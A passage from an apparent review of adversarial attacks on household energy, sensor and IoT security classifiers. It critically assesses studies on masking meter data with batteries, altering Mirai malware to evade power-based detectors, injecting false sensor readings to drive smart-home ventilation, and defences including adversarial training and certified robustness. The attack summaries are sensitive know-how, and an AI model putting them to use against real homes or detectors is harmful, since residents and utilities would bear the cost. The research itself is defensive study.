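As with edited readings, the size of the error is not a reliable measure of privacy. For the REDD light, the hidden Markov model's error fell from 96 to 45 watts, but its F1 score also fell, from 0.30 to 0.07. The model probably assigned almost no power to the light, so it produced fewer false alarms but also fewer correct detections.

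The six models may not be six independent tests. Two of them, the combination search and the hidden Markov model, have identical figures for the UK-DALE kettle, microwave and toaster, both with and without the battery.

Random battery use raised the UK-DALE error by only 19%, but its wear cost was 0.029, compared with 0.460 for the new learned policy. Wear cost in this simulation is proportional to the energy moved, so random use moved only about a sixteenth as much energy, and the comparison doesn't show whether the new policy's timing was good. DDQL-flat, an earlier learned method, is a fairer baseline because its wear cost was almost the same as the new policy's. It raised the error by 74% and cut F1 by 70%, so the new policy still did better, but by a much smaller margin.

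### How much battery, and how many days

The protection depends heavily on how much energy the battery can store and move:

| Battery capacity | Daily allowance | Increase in error | Reduction in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kWh | 8 kWh | 107.1% | 79.3% |
| 8 kWh | 6 kWh | 90.2% | 76.1% |
| 8 kWh | 4 kWh | 72.2% | 59.0% |
| 8 kWh | 2 kWh | 35.7% | 24.4% |
| 4 kWh | 8 kWh | 60.2% | 42.2% |
| 2 kWh | 8 kWh | 56.0% | 32.6% |
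| 12 kWh | 8 kWh | 107.2% | 82.6% |

A 2 kWh allowance covers only six ten-minute replays at 2 kW. The power limit matters less than the energy allowance. With a 2 kW limit, the attack raised the error by 110.2% and lowered F1 by 79.3%, the same F1 drop as with a 4 kW limit.

The main result comes from one day of data from one house in each dataset. For UK-DALE, the day was Monday 18 March 2013. Zhang and Mustafa averaged over five random seeds, but every seed used the same day's data, so their significance tests don't measure how much the result varies between days or homes.

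The REDD test day is unclear. The data description gives 19 to 29 April 2011 as the training period and 30 April as the test day, but the results table lists 29 April as the main test day. If the table is right, the test day may have been part of the training data. On 30 April, the error rose by 101% and F1 fell by 77%.

Zhang and Mustafa also tested the policy, without retraining it, on other days and in other houses. In five further UK-DALE tests, the error rose by 56% to 1,115% and F1 fell by 32% to 94%. The 1,115% comes from a day with a single active appliance, when the error rose from 7 watts to 90. In four further REDD tests, the error rose by 24% to 112% and F1 fell by 42% to 77%, so the main REDD day gave the best result on both measures. The policy had some effect in every test, but in one UK-DALE house F1 fell only from 0.84 to 0.57, so an eavesdropper there could still have detected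 many appliance runs.

### Costs and missing physics

In the main UK-DALE test, the battery appears to save money. Its energy cost was −1.224 and its wear cost was 0.460, for a total of −0.764, with no currency given. Zhang and Mustafa explain that it charged when electricity was cheap and discharged when it was expensive. But they didn't reward this policy for saving money, and they list no rule that the battery must end the day as full as it began. It could therefore supply up to 3.2 kWh of stored energy that the cost formula treats as free. The total also excludes the battery's purchase price.

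The simulated battery has no conversion losses either. At the 20% loss that Chen and colleagues give, a battery that stored 4 kWh a day would lose 0.8 kWh of it. *Privacy-preserving smart meter control strategy including energy storage losses* (2018) models losses from power conversion, internal resistance and self-discharge, so a more realistic simulation is possible.

A more serious gap is that none of the listed battery limits keeps the meter reading above zero, although Zhang and Mustafa say that the household sells no electricity back to the grid. If a house is drawing 240 watts and the battery replays a 2,000-watt kettle by discharging, the reading becomes −1,760 watts, so the house is exporting power. Any negative readings could account for some of the damage to models trained on ordinary loads, and a utility would easily notice them.

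Batteries can also increase false alarms about customers who don't have them. *Battery-Induced Load Hiding and Its Utility Consequences* reports that the false alarm rate for these customers rose from 0.15 to 0.37 when the utility's data included battery users.

### Attackers who expect a battery

All six models were trained on unmasked recordings and stayed fixed during the test. An eavesdropper who expected batteries could train a model on public recordings with simulated replays added. Zhang and Mustafa leave such adaptive attackers to future work, so nobody yet knows how much of the protection would remain.

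The small library would probably help such an attacker. It contains ten fixed traces, which the battery repeats exactly unless it reaches one of its limits. An attacker who trained a model to recognise these traces could subtract them from the total. Chen and colleagues anticipated this problem and varied each replayed reading by up to 5%.

The water-heater experiment also shows that masking can backfire. With 80- and 100-gallon tanks, the heater added so much load while the home was empty that the nearest-neighbour detector learned to associate high power with an empty home, and its accuracy rose.

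### Simulated batteries and built equipment

Zhang and Mustafa, and Man and colleagues, added a calculated battery trace to a recorded household load instead of running a real battery. This is a reasonable approximation with one reading a minute, because household and battery power add together, but it assumes that the battery follows its instructions exactly and without delay. If a levelling battery responded half a second late, it would leave a spike in the trace each time a kettle came on. A one-minute average would mostly hide that spike, but one-second readings would show it.

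Man and colleagues mention that the water-heater researchers also built a prototype, which ran in an occupied house and used 18 dimmable lamp circuits in place of a heating element. Over eight hours, it levelled part of the load and replayed appliance patterns while a real meter recorded the total. The test showed that simple equipment can shape a household's load as planned. But the detection scores come from simulation, so the prototype doesn't show how well the method would hide the residents' absences in practice.

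### Finding malware by its power draw

Power readings can also show what a single device is computing. Malware makes a camera's processor do extra work, which changes its power draw. The best-known example is Mirai, which spread in 2016 by scanning the internet for poorly protected devices and trying common passwords on them. Its scanning and login attempts produce a recognisable pattern in the infected device's power draw.

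Jung, Zhao and colleagues, in *IoT Botnet Detection via Power Consumption Modeling*, set up a small computer as a security camera, a router and a voice assistant in turn and attacked it with Mirai on a closed network. They measured its power 5,000 times a second and cut the trace into 1.5-second windows, because about 90% of the intrusions were shorter than that. A convolutional network labelled each window as normal service, idle, rebooting or under attack. Its accuracy reached up to 96.5%, and was about 90% on a type of device that was not in its training data.

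That system needed a bulky and expensive power monitor. In *DeepAuditor*, Jung, Feng and colleagues instead used a small meter that sits between a device and its power adapter, and their classifier reached up to 98.9% accuracy. They expect future smart plugs to include such a meter. A plug that reports once a second would be far too slow, because it would supply only one or two readings per window.

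To evade detection, malware only has to avoid resembling the examples on which the detector was trained. This is much easier than imitating normal power draw during an attack, which *DeepAuditor* considers nearly impossible.

### Extra computation on five phones

Zargarzadeh and Islam (2026), in *Evasion of IoT Malware Detection via Dummy Code Injection*, added harmless computation to Mirai's scanning phase. The extra work changed the power draw and slowed the scanning, which blurred its regular rhythm. They ran the altered malware on five Android phones from three manufacturers and tested six neural networks, each of which had to distinguish an idle phone, normal activity and Mirai. Averaged over four versions of the added computation, the results were:

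| Detector | Accuracy on unaltered traces | Altered malware judged harmless |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (recurrent) | 64% | 90% |
| LSTM autoencoder | 65% | 82% |
| Convolutional with attention | 72% | 49% |
| Two-way LSTM | 91% | 63% |
| Temporal convolutional | 95% | 63% |
| Two-way LSTM with convolution | 96% | 68% |

Zargarzadeh and Islam report an average success rate of 75.2%, but the 24 rates they publish average about 69%. The highest rates are the least informative because they come from detectors that misclassified more than a third of the unaltered traces. Those detectors may have missed much of the original malware too, but Zargarzadeh and Islam don't report how much. The last two detectors in the table provide better evidence because they made few mistakes on unaltered traces, so the added computation probably caused most of their failures.

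The detectors were fixed, as in the battery experiments. When Zargarzadeh and Islam retrained them on traces of the altered malware, the success rate fell to between 0.4% and 43.3%, depending on the detector and the malware version. They did not then design new versions to fool the retrained detectors.

They plot the running times of the original and altered malware, and describe the increase as minimal to significant, depending on the version. Slower scanning means the malware reaches fewer new devices per hour, but they don't report how many fewer. They also note that the longer scanning time could itself reveal the malware.

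Unlike in the battery simulations, real devices ran the altered code and drew the extra power. The measurement was less realistic. It came from each phone's own battery gauge, which the researchers read 1,000 times a second in windows of 150 milliseconds. They don't report how often the gauge refreshes, and if it does so less than 1,000 times a second, many of the 150 readings in a window would be copies. Malware on a phone might also be able to falsify the gauge's readings. The researchers assume that it can't, but an external meter would avoid the problem.

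The results may not carry over to household devices, and Zargarzadeh and Islam leave tests on embedded hardware to future work. Many cameras and thermostats have much slower processors than a phone, so the same extra computation would use a larger share of their capacity. That could change the power trace more, but it could also slow the malware more.

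## Studies of whole smart homes and what is known from the field

Most of the experiments above end when a model misclassifies its input. In a smart home, software may act on that error. If the house is wrongly classified as empty, for example, a controller might turn down the heating or an alarm might arm itself. To cause this, an attacker has to get false readings into a working system without being detected by its other sensors or the residents.

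### From a label to an action

Trigger-action platforms such as Samsung SmartThings and IFTTT run rules that residents write, such as "if the motion sensor detects someone at the door, turn on the porch light". Aghvamipanah, Amini and colleagues report in *Activity Recognition Protection for IoT Trigger-Action Platforms* that SmartThings has announced a service that uses classifiers to infer occupancy and activity from sensor data.

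Aghvamipanah and colleagues added false sensor readings to the real ones to stop a smart-home platform from recognising what a resident is doing. In one example, a false reading raised a cooktop's reported voltage by 1%, from 238.25 to 240.57 volts. The reading was meant to hide the cooking, but the home had a rule that turned the cooktop off above 240 volts, so it would have interrupted the cooking. To prevent this, they proposed a small computer in the home that runs copies of the rules and blocks any command that a false reading caused. They simulated this with five rules and a day of recorded data. The real readings triggered 252 actions, and the false ones triggered 42 more.

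Aghvamipanah and colleagues could only add readings, not change the real ones, because the platform needs the true readings to run the rules correctly. Attacks on images don't have this constraint.

The recordings cover about 180 hours of one person's life in an apartment with 236 sensors. A convolutional classifier labelled each minute with an activity and was right 91.72% of the time. The researchers computed perturbations on this classifier and tried them on three others:

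| Minutes classified correctly | Feed-forward | Recurrent | Deeper convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.6% | 78.1% | 87.5% |
| One-step gradient attack | 51.7% | 35.9% | 58.3% |
| One fixed perturbation for every minute | 4.1% | 4.4% | 9.0% |

Surprisingly, a fixed perturbation did more damage than one computed for each minute, probably partly because it changed more sensors, adding roughly 160 false readings a minute compared with 48. It could also flip on/off sensors, which the one-step attack left alone. A door sensor can only read open or closed, so a small numerical budget is a poor measure of such an edit.

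The mix of activities also exaggerates the effect. In one of the test weeks, the resident was at the office computer for 70% of the labelled minutes, so a perturbation that hides this activity removes most of the correct answers. All four classifiers also learned from the same apartment, so the transfer result has the same weakness as Singh and Sikdar's.

An attacker can also falsify a device's report of its own state. Ozmen, Song and colleagues (2023) distinguish spoofing, where the attacker reports an event that never happened, from masking, where the attacker suppresses the report of a real one. Either can make the home's software act on a false state. Fu, Du and colleagues warn that this can endanger residents, because the devices act automatically and affect their physical surroundings.

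One protection is to check each device's report against other sensors. If a lock reports that the door has opened, a nearby sensor should register it. *Haunted house* (2022) describes such a system in an office fitted out as a smart home, with 48 sensors and 22 types of event over two weeks, and considers attackers including one who can alter live sensor data. These checks constrain an attacker more than any rule about an image's pixels, because several readings must agree about the same physical event. *Evasion Attacks and Defenses on Smart Home Physical Event Verification* reports that, in tests with 12 controllable devices and 16 sensors, an attacker could still evade 71% of the physical patterns that two leading systems relied on.

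### SHATTER: cooling rooms for people who aren't there

The most detailed attack on a home's controls dates from 2023. Haque, Ngouen and colleagues, in *SHATTER*, studied a ventilation system that tracks each resident from room to room and supplies air according to what they are doing. Its temperature rule is roughly

$$0.3167\,Q\,(T_{\mathrm{room}} - T_{\mathrm{supply}}) = H_{\mathrm{people}} + H_{\mathrm{appliances}}$$

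where $Q$ is the airflow in cubic feet per minute, the temperatures are in degrees Fahrenheit and $H$ is heat in watts. If the room should be at 75°F and the supply air is at 55°F, a person who gives off 190 watts while cooking needs 30 cubic feet of air a minute. A similar rule covers carbon dioxide. An attacker who reports a cook in an empty kitchen makes the system cool it for nobody.

The attacker's false readings can be far from the true ones, as long as they get past an anomaly detector. For each resident and room, the detector learns which combinations of arrival time and length of stay are normal, and draws polygons around them. If someone who enters the bathroom at 2 pm normally stays 20 to 30 minutes, a reported stay of 45 minutes raises an alarm. The attacker must also keep the number of people constant and adjust the temperature and carbon dioxide readings to match their supposed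 locations.

Haque and colleagues used a solver to find the most expensive schedule of false locations that met these conditions. They planned ten minutes at a time because a whole day was too much to compute at once. The kitchen was the most attractive target because ventilating it for one person cost up to 2.69 cents a minute, compared with 0.13 cents for the bedroom.

The attacker also turns on real appliances in empty rooms by sending a voice assistant commands that people can't hear. The appliances fit the false activity, so an oven might heat up to match faked cooking.

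The attack used a month of minute-by-minute records from two homes, each with two residents. The monthly costs below are for the stronger of two detectors, except in the first row. The last row is the sum of two published figures.

| Monthly energy cost | House A | House B |
|---|---|---|
| Older attack, not designed to evade the detector | $775.83 | $518.50 |
| Always choosing the costliest permitted room | $517.51 | $307.06 |
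| SHATTER's schedule | $549.58 | $299.69 |
| SHATTER's schedule and triggered appliances | $674.51 | $359.72 |

The full attack raised House A's monthly cost to about 2.8 times its normal $244.69. Haque and colleagues conclude that the attack can raise consumption by more than 20%, but that figure covers only the extra effect of the triggered appliances. The solver had only a small advantage over the simple strategy, raising the cost by $32 more in House A but $7 less in House B.

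The attacker in these calculations knows the control algorithm, the detector and the data that trained it. When the attacker had half of that data, SHATTER's schedule cost House A $461.01 and House B only $132.95. Access to the room sensors mattered more than access to appliances. The extra cost from triggered appliances in House A fell from $124.93 to $33.74 when the attacker could access the sensors in only two of the four rooms. That extra cost was $93.05 when the attacker could access the sensors in all the rooms but only three of the 13 appliances.

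The detector was weak. It was 67% to 83% accurate when the researchers tested it on cruder attacks, and they say it had too little training data. They also assume that residents would notice an appliance starting up beside them, but they set no limit on how uncomfortable the rooms may become or how large the bill may grow. A family whose energy cost nearly triples would probably seek help to find out why.

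Haque and colleagues also built a model home at 1:24 scale, with five-watt bulbs standing in for people and appliances and small fans for the ventilation. They altered the sensor messages on its network, and energy use rose by 78% over one hour of recorded activity. The network attack was real, and they say a $35 Raspberry Pi could run it. The heating effect is less convincing, because the model's rooms were poorly insulated and the experiment left out carbon dioxide.

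Nobody appears to have repeated the ventilation attack in a full-size home. The closest later test on commercial equipment is in *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (2026), which concerns Matter, a standard that lets devices from different manufacturers work together. The test home included a commercial smart plug and bulb, and development boards that acted as lights, switches and locks. The researchers placed a Raspberry Pi between the devices and their controller. From there, an attacker could falsify sensor readings and send commands. This makes the access assumed in SHATTER more plausible, but the researchers did not test whether an attacker could fool a classifier.

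### Walking and activity recognition

Motion data from phones and watches adds to what can be inferred about a home's residents. In *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data*, Chathoth and Lee (2025) attacked models that use accelerometer and gyroscope data to recognise a person's walk or activity. They call the attack a backdoor, but it is an evasion attack because they never alter the classifier or its training data. They train a second network to generate a perturbation for each input, much as Baronov and colleagues did for time series.

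The walking model decides whether two recordings come from the same person, and the other two models distinguish six activities such as sitting and climbing stairs. The changes in the table are averages over all the sensor values:

| | Walking | MotionSense activities | UCI activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| People recorded | 118 | 24 | 30 |
| Random noise, average change 0.5: success | 7% | 20% | 67% |
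| Generator: success | 91% | 98% | 97% |
| Generator: average change | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Generator trained on a separate 10% of the data: success | 54% | 95% | 96% |
| Generator trained on a separate 10% of the data: average change | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The generator clearly beat random noise, but its changes were small only when it had access to the classifier's training data. When it used separate data, the changes to the activity recordings were eight to ten times as large, and larger than the average size of the noise. Chathoth and Lee still call these changes minimal. The MotionSense figure of 0.08 also comes from the easiest of six target labels, and the other five needed changes of 0.18 to 0.20.

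The separate data came from the same collections, and Chathoth and Lee don't say whether any person's recordings appear in more than one part. Their claim that the attacker needs only the classifier's output labels is also doubtful. Training uses the gradient of a loss that depends on the classifier's output, and they don't explain how to obtain that gradient from labels alone.

They tried three defences. One looks for separate clusters in the classifier's internal activity, and another, pruning, removes some of its connections. Neither helped, and the attack still succeeded 98% of the time after pruning. This is unsurprising, since both methods are meant to find or remove something planted in the model, which this attack doesn't involve. The third defence retrained the walking classifier on perturbed examples. The retrained classifier correctly classified 94.12% of the old generator's examples,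 but examples from a newly trained generator succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 91% before the retraining.

As with meter data, an attacker who can rewrite the readings could instead replay real ones, such as a recording of the owner's walk. Chathoth and Lee did not compare their method with replay.

### Telling identical devices apart

A classifier can also guard the home's network against impostor devices. No two chips run at exactly the same speed, so a program can time small tasks and identify the individual device from the results. Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses on ML- and hardware-based IoT device fingerprinting*, did this for 45 Raspberry Pis running identical software, with an average F1 of 0.96. They then tried to make one device pass for another:

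| Attack | Success, original model | Success, hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient | 31% | 16% |
| Iterated gradient | 88% | 16% |
| Iterated gradient with momentum | 85% | 18% |
| Projected gradient descent | 88% | 12% |
| Boundary attack | 25% | 9% |

The researchers hardened the model by training it on perturbed examples and then training a second model to imitate it. This lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

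The gradient attacks require full knowledge of the model, while the boundary attack needs only the model's outputs. The boundary attack took more than four days to compute, compared with about 12 minutes for projected gradient descent. It would also have failed under the rule that Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues suggest, which accepts a device only if at least half of its samples match.

They did not limit how conspicuous the changes could be, reasoning that nobody looks at timing data. The most successful perturbation budgets were 0.5 and 0.6, which would be at least half the full range if the data ran from 0 to 1. An easier way to impersonate a device is to copy its timing data and submit them from another machine. The researchers list this as a threat but did not test it.

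Changing the devices' temperature had much less effect than editing the data. The recordings ranged from about 30°C to over 60°C, and the researchers trained the model on one end of that range and tested it on the other. Accuracy went from 96.0% to 93.9% in one direction and 96.2% in the other, although accuracy for the worst-recognised device fell from 80% to about 65%. Heating a chip changes its timing but doesn't let an attacker control each of the 215 measurements.

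Network traffic differs from power and sensor signals because malware creates its own packets and can change them without breaking into a sensor. In *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026) sort the features of a connection by who controls them. The attacker chooses the number of packets, their size and the length of the connection, and these determine the rates. The replies, port numbers and protocol are fixed. Malware that sends a packet every 1.1 seconds instead of every second therefore lowers its packet rate by 9% and still produces valid traffic. To make a meter show 9% less power, someone must either falsify its readings or use less power.

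### Ways into the system

The 2024 survey *A Holistic Review of Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks in IoT Networks* lists openings at every stage, from fake data at the sensor to malware in the cloud. The evidence that an attacker could use them against a household classifier is uneven:

| Point of entry | What the attacker could change | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| The phone, plug or meter | Readings before they leave the device | Edits to recorded data |
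| The home network or hub | Readings in transit, and commands | Commercial Matter devices; SHATTER's scale model |
| The cloud account or platform | Stored readings, rules and commands | A simulated trigger-action platform |
| A voice assistant | Which appliances are really running | Inaudible commands in earlier research that Haque and colleagues cite |
| The sensor's surroundings | What the sensor measures | Radio attacks on Wi-Fi sensing |

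The last route needs no password, because anyone in the room can shine a torch at a light sensor or warm a thermostat with a hairdryer. This crude interference can trigger a simple rule, but a computed perturbation needs much finer control over the signal.

Radio may offer that control from a distance. Some systems recognise movement from the way people disturb Wi-Fi signals, and *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (2026) describes a remote attack meant to protect the people being sensed. On one dataset, the system labelled most of the perturbed signals "turn", whatever the person was doing. This could hide an activity, but it is less useful to someone who needs the system to report an empty room. The attack is also unusual because most earlier attacks on radio-based activity recognition were digital edits, according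 to the survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025).

Electromagnetic attacks on household products have so far been more successful at inferring what a device is doing than at falsifying its readings. *Injected and Leaked* (2026) describes how an attacker up to six metres away can beam a radio signal at a commercial smart fan and work out its speed from the reflections and distortions. Detecting the fan's sleep mode could then reveal when someone goes to bed. The experiment didn't falsify any sensor readings, and it seems nobody has demonstrated delivering a computed perturbation to a smart plug or household meter this way.

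### Is there a real case?

There appears to be no public record of anyone outside research using a computed perturbation to attack a household energy or sensor classifier. Haque and colleagues described false-data attacks on smart homes in general as mostly conceptual. However, a case could easily be missing from the available reviews.

The broadest study is *A Systematic Review on Crimes facilitated by Consumer Internet of Things Devices* by Brown, Tuptuk and colleagues (2025). Of the 253 papers on attacks that they found, 112 reported laboratory experiments, 51 reported simulations and 85 relied on speculation by experts, authors or users. Only five had real-world evidence, and that category includes demonstrations by security researchers on real products, so it isn't a count of crimes. Brown and colleagues searched six academic databases and excluded work without peer review, so police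 files, manufacturers' incident reports and news stories would not have appeared.

*A Holistic Review of Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks in IoT Networks* tabulates 20 studies, 13 on network intrusion, four on device identification and three on malware. None concerns household energy, but the review's scope was limited to those three kinds of security system.

A successful attack could also pass for an ordinary mistake. The activity classifier that Aghvamipanah and colleagues built is wrong for about 50 minutes of a ten-hour day even without an attacker. A few more errors would hardly stand out, and most homes have no independent record of what the residents were doing. An investigator who found a compromised hub would need the original readings, the altered ones and a copy of the model to prove that someone had optimised the false readings. Incident reports are more likely to record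 the break-in than how the false readings were optimised.

So the lack of known cases is weak evidence that no attacks have happened. Criminals usually have easier options, which is a better reason to expect few attacks.

### What an ordinary break-in achieves

Ordinary attacks on connected devices are common. Brown and colleagues cite a worldwide count of 77.9 million malware attacks on them in the first half of 2023, up from 57 million a year earlier, though many of these attacks probably failed.

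Haque and colleagues mention an attacker who publicly boasted of raising a home's temperature by 20°F. The 2017 report they cite attributes this to a bug in an internet-connected thermostat. That attacker didn't need a month of occupancy records, a copy of an anomaly detector or false readings from several rooms. The Matter attack also makes deception unnecessary for many purposes, because someone who controls the hub can unlock the door or disable the alarm directly.

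*Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors* (2026) reports a three-week study in a private apartment, with the residents' consent. The researchers assumed an attacker with limited expertise. Using ordinary hardware and no training data from the home, they could still infer household activity from its wireless traffic, so a burglar may be able to tell whether anyone is home without breaking into anything.

A computed perturbation makes more sense if the attacker can reach the sensors but not the controls. SHATTER assumes this, on the grounds that controllers are harder to compromise and are wired to the fans and vents. A computed perturbation could also suit someone who must go unnoticed for months, such as an electricity thief, although scaling down the readings may work if the utility's checks are weak. Householders who want privacy don't have to break in, because they already own the sensors and can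 legally install a battery or a filtering computer.

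## Tests of defences

A defence that stops existing attacks may fail against a new attack designed to defeat it, as Chathoth and Lee found when they trained a new generator against their retrained walking classifier. An adaptive evaluation tests for this by giving the attacker access to both the model and the defence and allowing a new attack. Few tests on household data are adaptive, and many run on hardware that would not fit in a smart plug.

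### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training looks for model parameters that keep the loss low even on the worst permitted version of each training input:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

In adversarial training, projected gradient descent approximates the inner maximum, which is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. An attacker with a 30-watt budget can lower the kettle classifier's score by up to 60. Lowering the classifier's threshold from 2,000 watts to 1,940 offsets this, so the attacked trace (270, 2,250, 270) scores 40 and stays "on". But the change also raises the score of a 1,980-watt fan heater from −20 to 40, so it is wrongly classified as a kettle.

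*Mitigating Over-Generalization in Anomalous Power Consumption Detection using Adversarial Training* (Madabhushi and Dewri, 2025) tests the detection of demand manipulation on household power data. In this attack, someone takes over many water heaters, thermostats and car chargers and switches them on together to destabilise the grid. A detector in each home forecasts the next minute's power from the last 60 minutes and raises an alarm if the forecast's error is large compared with the average error so far.

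A simple feed-forward network adapted to the surge too readily. When the researchers added 12 kW to a recording for three hours, the forecast soon climbed with it, so the error disappeared. They therefore changed the last reading in 5% of the training windows by 4 to 13 kW and kept the true next value as the target. After this training, the network's forecasts stayed below 5 kW even when the surge was 50 kW. Averaged over 2,000 simulated attacks on one home, training with the one-step method had these effects:

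| Network | Attacked minutes detected | False alarms on normal minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 55% → 99% | 48% → 5% |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 51% → 95% | 44% → 12% |
| Convolutional and recurrent | 96% → 96% | 6% → 5% |

More elaborate training sometimes did harm. With two iterated methods, the recurrent network detected only 45% and 56% of attacked minutes.

Madabhushi and Dewri departed from the training formula by reversing the sign of the gradient, so their changes reduced the forecast error instead of increasing it. Random changes of the same size worked about as well for the feed-forward network. The network probably improved because its training data included sudden surges, and the gradient calculation added little.

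The test surges ranged from 1 to 100 kW, but a 100-amp supply at 230 volts carries only 23 kW, so the smaller surges are more informative. For surges under 20 kW that affected more than 70% of readings, the feed-forward network's detection rate rose from 28% to 89%. The combined network, which had looked best before training, rose only from 61% to 63%, and its false alarms rose from 36% to 41%.

A home that nobody is attacking would also have more false alarms than the table shows. Madabhushi and Dewri set the feed-forward network's alarm threshold at the 80th percentile of scores on normal data, so about a fifth of ordinary minutes, nearly five hours a day, would exceed it. The rates in the table are lower because the score divides each error by the average error, which the surges raise. If the average error is normally 0.2 kW, an ordinary minute with an error of 0.3 kW scores 1.5, well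 above the threshold of 0.92. If surges cause errors of 50 kW in a tenth of the minutes, the average rises to about 5.2 kW and the same minute scores 0.06.

None of the test attacks used knowledge of the defence. The closest to an adapted attack was a gradually rising load, which lowered the feed-forward network's detection rate from 99% to 80%. An attacker who could query the detector might find a slower rise that it misses more often.

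The feed-forward network fits on a cheap device. It has about 6,200 parameters and took up 0.067 MB when loaded, compared with 12 MB for the combined network. Adversarial training slows training but doesn't enlarge the finished network.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered data in some tests but not in others. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* reports that further training on attacked examples raised accuracy under attack by up to 18.6%, with no loss on unaltered signals. The device-identification model of Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues lost about two percentage points of accuracy on unaltered data.

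### Hiding the gradient

Some defences make a model's gradient useless without changing its decisions, which researchers call gradient masking. The kettle classifier multiplies its score by 0.05 before turning it into a probability. If the developer replaces 0.05 with 50, every label stays the same, but for a score of 40 a computer rounds the probability to exactly 1 and the gradient to zero. The fast gradient sign method then gives no direction for changing the signal. An attacker can still compute the edited signal (270, 2,250, 270) on the original version, and the masked classifier labels that signal "off" too.

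An attacker can use a substitute model in place of that original version. The substitute learns roughly where the target's label changes, and its gradient is not masked. Singh and Sikdar therefore argue that their attack evades all defences based on gradient masking. The argument is sound for a defence that only masks gradients, but they did not test the attack against a masked classifier or any other defence. The same reasoning applies to Wang and Srikantha's attack, which trains a substitute on the target's outputs.

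Singh and Sikdar also found in *Safeguarding IoT Ecosystems from Adversarial Example Attacks* that attacks weaken when the attacker knows less about the model. Keeping a model private therefore helps, but it isn't enough, because their attack without queries still changed many of the target's labels.

Masking can also happen by accident, as it may have in the load-monitoring toolkit that Bousbiat and colleagues used. One warning sign is that an iterated attack does worse than a single-step attack, as happened with the recurrent network on PowerCons.

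Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues trained a second model to imitate their hardened one, a technique that can mask gradients. But their boundary attack, which uses no gradients, also became less successful, so masking is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

### Proving that a small change cannot matter

A certificate is a proof that no change to the input within a stated limit can alter the model's output. The proof also covers attacks not yet invented, so knowing about the defence doesn't help an attacker who stays within the limit.

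The usual method is randomised smoothing. The defender adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model on every noisy copy and takes the most common label. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, gives the guaranteed radius as

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are cautious estimates of the vote shares of the winning label and the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. No change with a Euclidean size below $r$ can alter the label.

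With 100 watts of noise on each reading, the classifier labels about 63% of copies of the trace (240, 2,280, 240) "on", which gives a radius of 33 watts. The edit that hid this kettle has a Euclidean size of 52 watts, so it correctly falls outside the certificate. For a 2,500-watt kettle, the radius would be about 408 watts. Certifying that radius means showing with 99.9% confidence that nearly all copies are labelled "on", which takes more than 300,000 copies. A smart plug could not run that many for each window.

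Certified robustness is usually lower than the robustness a model shows in tests. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), measured robustness exceeded certified accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Part of the gap arises because the measured figure leaves out inputs that the model misclassified without an attack. The test also used edits transferred from another model, and a stronger attack might have narrowed the gap.

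### A distance that allows stretching

If a household boils the kettle one minute later, its power readings might change from (240, 2,280, 240, 240) to (240, 240, 2,280, 240) watts. Two readings change by 2,040 watts each, for a Euclidean distance of 2,885 watts. A limit of 30 watts per reading would rule out this change, even though the kettle used the same power for the same length of time.

Dynamic time warping (DTW) lines up the two traces before comparing them and can match one reading to several neighbours, so the distance between these traces is zero. DTW is a better measure of whether a change is harmless for a model that identifies which appliances ran. It is a poor measure for energy theft, because stretching a boil from three minutes to five also gives a distance of zero but adds 68 watt-hours.

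Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, describe the first anomaly detector with a certificate in this distance. Their method makes 1,000 noisy copies of a window of 50 readings and compares the median anomaly score with the alarm threshold. This gives a Euclidean radius $r$, which they convert into a DTW radius $e$, with 99.9% confidence. If $r$ is no larger than a quantity $R$, the window has no guarantee and $e$ is zero. Otherwise the radius is

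$$e = \sqrt{(r^2 - R^2) + M^2} - M$$

$R$ and $M$ are based on the distance between each reading and the highest or lowest value within four readings of it, whichever is further away in value. $R$ is the Euclidean norm of these distances, and $M$ is the largest of them. If the readings in a window are constant, both are zero, so the DTW radius equals the Euclidean radius.

The guarantee is lost when a kettle boils. If the boil lasts three one-minute readings, those three and the four on each side can each change by 2,040 watts, so $R$ is about 6,770 watts. With 1,000 copies, $r$ cannot exceed roughly 2.5 times the standard deviation of the noise. Any guarantee would therefore require noise with a standard deviation of about 2,700 watts on every reading, which is more than the kettle draws. The method could protect readings from a quiet night far better than readings taken when appliances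 switch on.

Liu and colleagues tested three detectors on eight datasets, including spacecraft telemetry, server measurements, card payments and water data, but no household power data. The share of windows with any guarantee ranged from 11% to almost 100%. They describe the loss of accuracy as minimal, but the F1 score rose in 13 of the 24 combinations of detector and dataset and fell in 11. On data from a Mars rover, one detector's F1 fell from 0.911 to 0.706. Adding more noise enlarges the radius but can make the detector much less accurate. On the server data, raising the noise from 1.0 to 2.0 increased the average radius from 0.121 to 0.456 and cut F1 from 0.673 to 0.315.

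They also ran an existing DTW attack against one of the detectors:

| F1 score | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, Euclidean certificate | Attack, DTW certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 |
| Servers | 0.575 | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 |
| Water | 0.516 | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 |
| UCR-1 | 0.682 | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 |

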